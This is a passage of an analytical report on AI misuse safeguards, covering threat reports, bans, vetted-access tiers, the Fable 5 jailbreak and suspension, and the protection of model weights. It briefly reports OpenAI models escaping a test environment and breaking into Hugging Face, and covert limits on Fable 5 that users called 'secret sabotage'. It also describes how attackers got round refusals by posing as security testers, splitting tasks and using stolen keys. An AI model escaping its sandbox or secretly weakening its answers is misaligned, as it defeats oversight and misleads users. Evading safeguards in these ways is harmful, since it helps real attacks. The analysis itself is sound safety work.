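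Anthropic may also have missed misuse of Fable. Its report can include only the misuse its staff found, and careful attackers may be both harder to catch and more likely to want the best model. Stronger monitoring on Fable would make missed misuse less likely.

How much the finding proves depends on how much misuse Fable would have attracted without its extra safeguards. Suppose that a report contains 30 independent cases, and that a new model with ordinary safeguards would have accounted for 5% of them. The chance of seeing none would be

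0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%,

so the absence would mean very little. If the expected share were 20%, the chance would fall to about one in 800, and the absence would be strong evidence that something had kept attackers away. Both shares are invented. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how often users attempted and achieved misuse on each model, per million conversations, over the same months. Its report gives no such rates.

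### The cyber record

Attackers have used Claude to do damage through cyberattacks, where they can act on a model's help immediately and without a laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

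The attackers got past the model's training to refuse by posing as security professionals testing a client's defences. The sustained volume of their activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The other targets may have escaped for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything it reported. Some targets may also have had good defences.

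Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the accounts were used to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% were used to move through a network that the attacker had already entered. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second six months.

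Anthropic sees this rise as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous. That may well be true, but the percentages alone can't show it. Suppose a company bans 100 accounts in the first period, 33 of them at medium risk or higher. In the second period, it again bans 33 such accounts, but the number of low-risk accounts it bans falls from 67 to 26 because better classifiers deter beginners. The riskier share rises from 33% to 56%, although the number of riskier accounts is the same. The rise could therefore reflect better safeguards, more dangerous attackers or a change in which cases the investigators studied closely.

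The trend is even harder to interpret because the 832 accounts are only those for which Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attacker's techniques, and more active accounts probably left more evidence. In support of Anthropic's concern, however, the least skilled actors used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, which suggests that beginners can now attempt much of what experts do.

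The operations in the September 2026 report caused more visible damage. Anthropic's main cases include these:

| Actor | Targets | What the actor achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Group linked to Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Software, retail, airline and other companies | More than a terabyte from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another |
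| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | About 50 organisations | Student data, citizen records and more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 political and related organisations | Access to at least 14, including about 140,000 records from a campaign platform |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Hotel and finance platforms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim and stolen access to AI models |

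In every case, the attackers had already succeeded against at least one victim before Anthropic cut them off. Anthropic says none depended on an entirely new kind of attack. They used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched flaws, and they used AI to do work that would once have taken a team.

These attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which had weaker cyber protections than Fable. Their record shows what misusers can do with capable models that lack Anthropic's strongest safeguards, but it is a poor test of those safeguards. The record would be a better baseline if Anthropic reported how many similar operations its safeguards stopped early.

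Bans work poorly when the attacker doesn't own the account. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid model. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing such an account also cuts off the legitimate customer, and the thief can switch to another key. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and never compromised its own systems.

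### A rocket cell and other misuse outside the thresholds

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and worked on two longer-range missile projects. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz writes that the context makes clear it is the Houthi militia. The engineers ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

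Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The engineers hid what the software was for and spread the work across sessions so that no single conversation revealed the whole project. They test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon, but it can't show that its safeguards prevented them from doing so. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built simulation tools that they could run without Claude.

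The case shows that a refusal rate for single requests can be a poor measure of how well safeguards work against a whole project. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another group, an Iranian operation that was building spyware, but that the safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into smaller tasks. If a project needs 20 pieces of code and each looks harmless, a 90% refusal rate for openly harmful requests offers very little protection.

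Conventional weapons fall outside the biological, chemical and cyber thresholds that trigger the safeguards discussed so far. Anthropic's general usage policy bans weapons development at any level of capability, and the company has recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons work. Anthropic can therefore act without a threshold, but it added these classifiers after people had begun to misuse the model.

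Much of the harm in Anthropic's report isn't covered by a dangerous-capability threshold either. A China-based company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation that investigators sampled, because each one looked like ordinary role-play and the fraud was visible only across the whole operation.

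In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The subscriber also had Claude remove a requirement for legal authorisation from one part of the platform. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped further design work with Claude, but the platform was already running on local models, so the surveillance stayed in place.

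A policy aimed at mass-casualty attacks can be worth having even if it does nothing about dating fraud. But people were actually deceived or put under surveillance in these cases, while the dangers in the biology cases may never materialise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature and finds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Companies may therefore keep learning about some kinds of harm from their own enforcement cases.

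### What OpenAI and Google have found

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024 and had reported more than 40 networks by the time it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The cases in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are scams, covert influence campaigns and one operation that the company calls "virtual targeting". None involves biological weapons. OpenAI may have seen no such cases, or may have chosen not to publish them.

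In October 2025, OpenAI said it had no evidence that its models were giving attackers novel offensive abilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). This was somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic's later cases suggest that checking for novel abilities is too narrow a test. Attackers can do great damage with familiar methods if a model lets them work faster and against more targets.

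OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 describes a campaign with more influence than any the company had previously disrupted. A Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that the campaign had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. OpenAI rated its impact five on a six-level scale. But the operators' own reports are unreliable evidence of what they achieved, because they asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

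Most of the influence campaigns in Anthropic's report reached few real people. One produced at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites and attracted hardly any readers. Banning its operators removed a great deal of propaganda but probably prevented little harm. The campaigns that reached more people mostly involved state media, which already had an audience.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. It draws partly on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates break-ins for the victims and can therefore find attacks that the AI company never noticed.

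In one such case, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a campaign that compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. A company that reviews suspicious accounts once a day could miss the whole operation. By contrast, when a Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design an automated attack system, Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets while the group was still trying to build it. This is among the more plausible examples in these reports of enforcement coming early enough to reduce harm.

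A second Chinese espionage group moved between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, so no one company could see all of its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that some attackers use different models for different parts of an operation. Others avoid the companies' platforms. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that one group ran a local model on hijacked cloud computers during a campaign against American medical facilities.

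In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Anthropic's report from the same month describes attacks that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. The two findings are compatible because, in Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that by November, Google was describing a system that found and exploited software flaws with no human involvement, and had linked it to activity against French websites. But Google's chief threat analyst said that most attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, only faster and on a larger scale.

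### Why bans are a poor measure of harm prevented

The number of accounts a company bans is roughly the product of three things:

bans ≈ misusers × share detected × accounts per misuser.

Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model, each with one account. The company detects 10% of these people and bans their 100 accounts. A year later there are still 1,000 misusers, but the company detects 20% of them and each now has five accounts, so it bans 1,000 accounts. Bans have risen tenfold, although the company has caught only twice as many people and the number of misusers has not changed.

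The number of accounts per misuser varies widely. The Iranian spyware operation used free accounts across 16 organisations, each with a single operator. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building a drone swarm, but the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was acting every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts used in campaigns to copy its models, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). A few weeks of those bans could exceed the total number of weapons-related bans OpenAI has made.

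Even an accurate count of misusers would not show what they would have done without a ban. A ban may stop an extortionist who was about to attack a hospital, or it may close the account of someone who had already finished, as in Mali. It may also remove someone who posed no danger, since companies also ban people for using a service from a country where it is not allowed.

Bans also need to keep users from returning. The chikungunya platform's operator returned within days, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier ban. When OpenAI acted against a Cambodian scam network in August 2026, it tried to prevent a return by blocking new registrations as well as existing accounts, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Anthropic can now require users to verify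 their identity if it suspects them of reselling access or connecting from a country it does not serve.

The speed of detection matters as much as the difficulty of returning. If an operator works for 30 days before each ban and needs three days to get back in, the operator loses 3 days in every 33, or about 9% of their time. If the company detects each new account within three days, the operator loses at least half. Companies could report both intervals without revealing how they catch people, and these figures would be far more informative than the number of accounts closed.

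The share of misuse that companies detect is harder to measure, because nobody can count the cases that everyone missed. Outside investigators could help estimate part of it. If incident responders found 50 attacks in which criminals had used Claude, and Anthropic had independently flagged 20 of them, its detection rate for attacks of that kind would be about 40%. Some overlap clearly exists, since Microsoft published its own analysis in July 2026 of a method used by the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report. But none of the companies' reports compares the cases the company flagged with those outside investigators found, and the estimate would still omit attacks that neither noticed.

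## Restricting who may use a model

Besides banning people who have misused a model, companies can decide in advance who may use it or its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026 with their strongest cyber models.

In a staged release, a company opens a model to a small group first and to larger groups later, so that it can find faults while few people can exploit them. An identity check confirms that users are who they claim to be. Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that the company withholds from the public. Regional blocks deny access by location, though covert users in the biology cases got around Anthropic's. A company can also offer one model in two versions, with stronger safeguards on the public one.

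Some restrictions block only certain requests. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. Some security tools built on Claude Mythos 5 return only certain results, such as a vulnerability or a suggested patch, and refuse requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*.

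### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It judged that models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. No one else did, even to a version with heavier safeguards. The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this.

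Cloud providers helped to enforce the restriction. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes access through one American data-centre region for organisations on an approved list.

The restriction seems to have failed on the first day. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays an account that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity. They got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and they still had access two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic opened an investigation and had found no sign that the group had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s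 restricted Mythos AI model*.

Nobody appears to have been harmed, but that was because these users did not want to attack anyone. A criminal group with the same contractor could also have had access for two weeks. Still, access by a handful of intruders posed a much smaller risk than a public release would have.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, a less guarded version. Requests that Fable 5 blocks go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

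Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to TechSpot, Fable 5.1 refuses certain risky requests about hacking and science, while Mythos 5.1 refuses less but is available only to cybersecurity and research organisations that have been approved.

The two versions share the same model weights, so the restriction on Mythos is only as strong as the safeguards on Fable. In April, an outsider who wanted Mythos Preview's abilities had to get into an approved organisation's account, but now anyone who wants those of Mythos 5.1 can buy a Fable subscription and try to jailbreak it. A paired release gives the public far more of the model's value, but it relies on misuse classifiers to protect abilities that were previously protected by restricted access.

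There is little public information on the two 5.1 models because Anthropic's September threat report covers only activity the company disrupted up to August, before their release.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

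The government's letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government issued the order after learning of their report. A safeguard failure led to the suspension, but Anthropic knew of no attack that had resulted from that failure.

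Anthropic argues that the failure was minor. It gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but Amazon and the government had the report and could check its account.

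If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave an attacker no more help than other public models would, and the suspension prevented little harm. Riegler and colleagues observe that the two sides had no shared way to state how much a jailbreak adds to what is already available. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4, based on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time.

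Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

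The episode also shows that an AI company may know little about its users. The order covered only foreign nationals, but without identity checks, Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too. The government put similar pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports.

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI gave a small group of "alpha testers" the first access to Astra's full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers are responsible for protecting critical infrastructure and include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. That may protect them from attackers looking for a way in, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to trace a leak or an attack back to a tester. Outsiders depend on OpenAI, which monitors the group, to tell them.

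Other customers got a more limited Astra. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme could use it for common cyber-defence tasks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI allowed secure code review, for example, but blocked the creation of exploits (code that attacks a flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Ordinary paying users had to wait longer. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised.

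Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes Daybreak's two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models adapted for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models specially trained to find vulnerabilities, test security and confirm that an exploit works.

OpenAI plans to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities to Blue after the alpha testers. The word "defensive" may understate what Blue members will receive. OpenAI tested how often Astra could turn a recent browser flaw into a working attack, and it notes that the results reflect the abilities available with Blue access. Each organisation that joins Blue could therefore gain a strong attacking tool, so the benefit of the early restriction will depend on how carefully OpenAI chooses the members.

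### Why the text of a request is not enough

Companies restrict access by identity because much cybersecurity and biology work is dual-use, meaning that the same request can serve an attacker or a defender. Bayes' rule shows what a classifier can learn from such a request:

odds that the sender is an attacker = odds before reading × (chance that an attacker sends this request ÷ chance that a defender does).

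If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send the request, the last factor is 1, and only information outside the text can change the odds, such as the sender's employer, past work or account behaviour.

A company that doesn't know who its users are has to refuse many honest people or help some attackers. Anthropic chose to refuse, and set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block ambiguous requests and, as a precaution, many that were probably harmless. A security researcher who writes the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked one morning and approved that afternoon, after verification changed only what Anthropic knew about the researcher.

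Suppose 980 defenders and 20 attackers want help with the same dual-use task. A company that refuses everyone to stop the 20 attackers also turns away all 980 defenders. If it instead vetted applicants and admitted, at invented rates, 80% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, 784 defenders and one attacker would get in, which would be an excellent result. To judge a real programme, outsiders would need to know how many attackers apply and how many get through. The attacker who gets in would also have a less guarded model than the public has, and could do more damage with it than the other 19 could have done with the public version.

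Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out how the company vets people. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
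| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual must have a government-issued photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic asks for evidence that the team does red-teaming for a living, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Some classifiers still apply to approved users, and every tier prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data.

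### Stolen keys, insiders and favoured firms

Identity checks protect a model only if the person who passed them is the person using it. Criminals in Anthropic's September report used stolen API keys for weeks at a time. Anthropic's main answer is to make keys expire: Defense Access has allowed only keys that last seven days or less, and Anthropic set 15 December 2026 as the date to end the use of long-lived keys altogether. A thief who takes a seven-day key at a random point in its life can use it for three and a half days on average, compared with about three weeks in one of the reported cases. But a thief who still has access to the victim's network may take the next key.

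A vetted customer could also resell the model to people whom nobody has vetted. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a member offers to clients, and the clients may not direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. These rules should stop an honest company from passing on access by accident. To detect dishonest members, Anthropic needs records, and it generally requires members to let it retain their data. However, organisations already exempt from this requirement for Fable or Mythos can stay exempt for their internal work.

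Vetted people can also misuse access that is legitimately theirs. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members, of whom there were about 200 in June according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, to the Specialized tier. At 25 users each, that could be 5,000 people. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing or leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one incident would be

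1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 39%.

A programme could therefore choose its members very well and still expect an incident every couple of years.

A good professional record doesn't guarantee good conduct either. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access, and such a person might look like a good candidate. Vetting does at least attach a real name to the account. Anthropic has members' passport details and can read their conversations, so a member who attacks someone runs a much greater risk than a thief using a stolen key does.

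A third objection is that restricting access can be unfair. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without access may lose business to one that has it. Foreign organisations have particular reason to worry, because the US government helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones.

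The companies reply that many organisations can benefit without direct access. Through a partner programme, OpenAI lets approved firms build its cyber models into the security products and services they sell. A small hospital, which may not have the staff to use Astra well itself, could be better protected if its security supplier is a member. This doesn't help rival suppliers left out of the programme. Even if this is unfair, a programme that favours large companies may still protect more people than one open to everybody.

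### What defenders and scientists lose

Much of the evidence on how restrictions burden legitimate users is anecdotal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 caused frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. Security teams that relied on either model lost it without warning for at least two to three weeks.

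Anthropic has published one direct comparison of two versions of the same model on the same work, for the 5.2 models that succeeded the 5.1 pair. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. The 0.7-point loss suggests that the safeguards rarely interfere with general science. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic gives scores for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2, so the safeguards' effect on performance remains unknown in the fields where it is probably largest.

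The loss in protein design could be large. eWeek reports that Anthropic's scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up this work roughly tenfold while outside researchers were still waiting for a biology access programme. Anthropic has since opened one for the life sciences. Other laboratories might gain less, because the tenfold figure describes Anthropic's staff using the company's own product. Outside researchers would also have had some help from the weaker model that answers when Fable refuses, so they lost only the difference between the two models.

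Users can adapt to a refusal, by applying for access or using another tool, only if they know about it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" in June over covert limits on what Fable 5 would do, and that the company backed down. Covert limits might slow an attacker who doesn't notice them, but an honest researcher could easily mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

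### The head start for defenders

Anthropic expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to match Mythos Preview's abilities soon. If defenders get such a model first, they can fix their software before attackers have a comparable one. Restricting access could then reduce harm even if every restriction eventually fails.

Defenders have found many flaws. Before the April announcement, Mythos Preview had identified thousands that were previously unknown. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. Maintainers have patched both. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to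 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In the same announcement, Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching what these models find. Suppose defenders have a 100-day head start, find 10,000 serious flaws and can fix 50 a day. They will fix 5,000 before attackers catch up, even if a better model finds 20,000. A longer head start or more people to write and check patches would then do more good than a stronger model. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security groups may therefore have achieved more per dollar than its model credits did.

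A patch also has to reach the computers that need it. Anthropic's threat report lists rushing to exploit newly patched flaws as a method of opportunistic criminals, who attack organisations that have not yet installed the update. A published patch can therefore increase the danger for months to a hospital that updates its systems twice a year.

The number of flaws fixed is a much better measure of benefit than the number found, but it overstates the harm avoided, because attackers would never have discovered or used many of those flaws. To estimate how many fixes prevented attacks, researchers could track the flaws that partners found and count how many were later used against unpatched systems. If attackers used 2% of them, a similar share of the 5,000 fixes, about 100, might have prevented attacks on patched systems. This estimate would be rough, because publishing a patch can draw attackers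 to a flaw, but it would be a better measure of harm avoided than the count of 10,000 discoveries.

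## Protecting model weights from theft and copying

A company can vet users, screen their requests and ban them only while its model runs on computers it controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere, with no classifier checking the answers and no account to close. The stolen model is still trained to refuse some requests, but a thief can remove that training with further training. Anthropic concedes in a footnote to its ASL-3 standard that removing it is probably easy, and that a model whose weights are public might never pass the red-teaming that the standard requires.

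Running a stolen model is also cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a model. At that price, ten million tokens, about 7.5 million words, would cost a thief under $50. A company can patch a jailbreak within days, but it can't recall stolen weights. If the thief publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can use the model.

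### The attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or roughly ten other groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks that exploit unknown flaws.

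The standard covers theft by fewer employees than this list suggests. Anthropic excludes anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and these employees are the best placed to steal the weights. Other employees would have to break in or trick a colleague.

Anthropic uses more than 100 controls to protect its model weights. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore shouldn't be able to use it to reach the weights. Company laptops run only approved programs, and some changes to sensitive code need extra review. Anthropic also logs access to the weights and sets decoys for intruders. Partners that host its models must have equivalent protections.

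The least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The time needed to copy a model is

time = size of the weights ÷ outbound rate.

A company can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. RAND estimates that the weights of leading models take up terabytes. A thief could copy two terabytes in under six hours at 100 megabytes per second, but it would take 23 days at one megabyte per second, giving the company much longer to notice. The company can set a low limit without cutting off its customers, because the text they receive takes up little space. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it still had to make them much tighter.

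Anthropic left out the most capable states because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they can already do. That was plausible for Claude Opus 4. But a state could sell or publish a stolen model, or store it so carelessly that criminals obtain it, as Stein-Perlman (2025) observes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Anthropic's reasoning is also weaker for its newer models, since the company concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

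### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers a system can probably stop. The table also includes the company commitments that Stein-Perlman described in August 2025.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Company commitments, August 2025 |
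|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Google DeepMind, for its most capable model at the time |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Anthropic's ASL-3, without many of the insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Google DeepMind, once a model can fully automate AI research |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Anthropic's planned ASL-4 |

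At RAND's SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers and logs every sensitive use. At SL3, staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 calls for isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's bandwidth controls are an early step towards those hardware limits.

OpenAI doesn't fit in the table because it did not name the attackers it could stop. It said only that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and Stein-Perlman guessed that its security was slightly above SL2. OpenAI planned to write a stricter standard later. Stein-Perlman considers SL3 appropriate for 2025 models because criminals who stole one could publish it. Stein-Perlman therefore judges Google DeepMind's SL2 inadequate.

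The companies' plans for the top two levels were never firm. Google DeepMind presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. Anthropic took a similar position in February 2026 on defences against the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a detailed standard for the top level, appeared only in 2026, about two years after RAND defined that level.

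### Evidence that the protections work

Most public evidence is companies' descriptions of their own controls. Anthropic's description is detailed enough for a specialist to judge whether the design is sensible. Anthropic also mentions continuing work on "exceptions and bypasses", which suggests some controls did not yet apply everywhere.

Outside audits provide some independent support. Anthropic holds several security certificates, including ISO 27001, some of which required an audit. These certificates cover a company's general security practices and don't establish that a criminal gang would fail to steal a model. Outside auditors also reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic does not reproduce their findings, so readers can't tell how serious the weaknesses were or whether the company fixed them all.

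Penetration tests, in which hired experts attack the company's systems, would be better evidence. Anthropic says it runs them regularly, but its ASL-3 report doesn't say how many teams tried to reach the weights, how long they had or how far they got. The company has published these details for its jailbreak bounties, so outsiders know much more about how well its classifiers resist attack than about how well it protects its weights.

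RAND counted at least one disclosed case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that another model had leaked. No company appears to have confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights since then.

Other failures have come fairly close. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor could use the model but are not known to have copied it. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a test environment that the company had called "highly isolated" and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach*. The article mentions no loss of weights, and copying terabytes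 of data is much harder to hide than sending a few commands. But OpenAI was wrong about how isolated the environment was, and outsiders could not have known that beforehand.

### Why the absence of known thefts proves little

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may never notice the theft. RAND reports that the most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

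Suppose there was a 20% chance that someone stole a leading model's weights in the past two years, and that the public would learn of such a theft only one time in ten. If no theft has come to light, the chance falls only to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If the public would learn of the theft nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 2%. These figures are invented, but they show that the lack of known thefts is better evidence about some thieves than others. An extortionist has to tell the victim and may publish the file, while an intelligence agency would try to keep its copy secret. The record is therefore mildly reassuring about criminals, who are among the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop, but it is very little evidence about states. It also can't show whether the controls stopped criminals or none seriously tried.

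### Security claims that outsiders cannot check

Stein-Perlman finds the companies' security claims either too modest for the risk or doubtful. xAI claimed that a motivated attacker without state backing could not steal its critical model information. Stein-Perlman called this very implausible because xAI gave no evidence and even Google does not claim that level of security.

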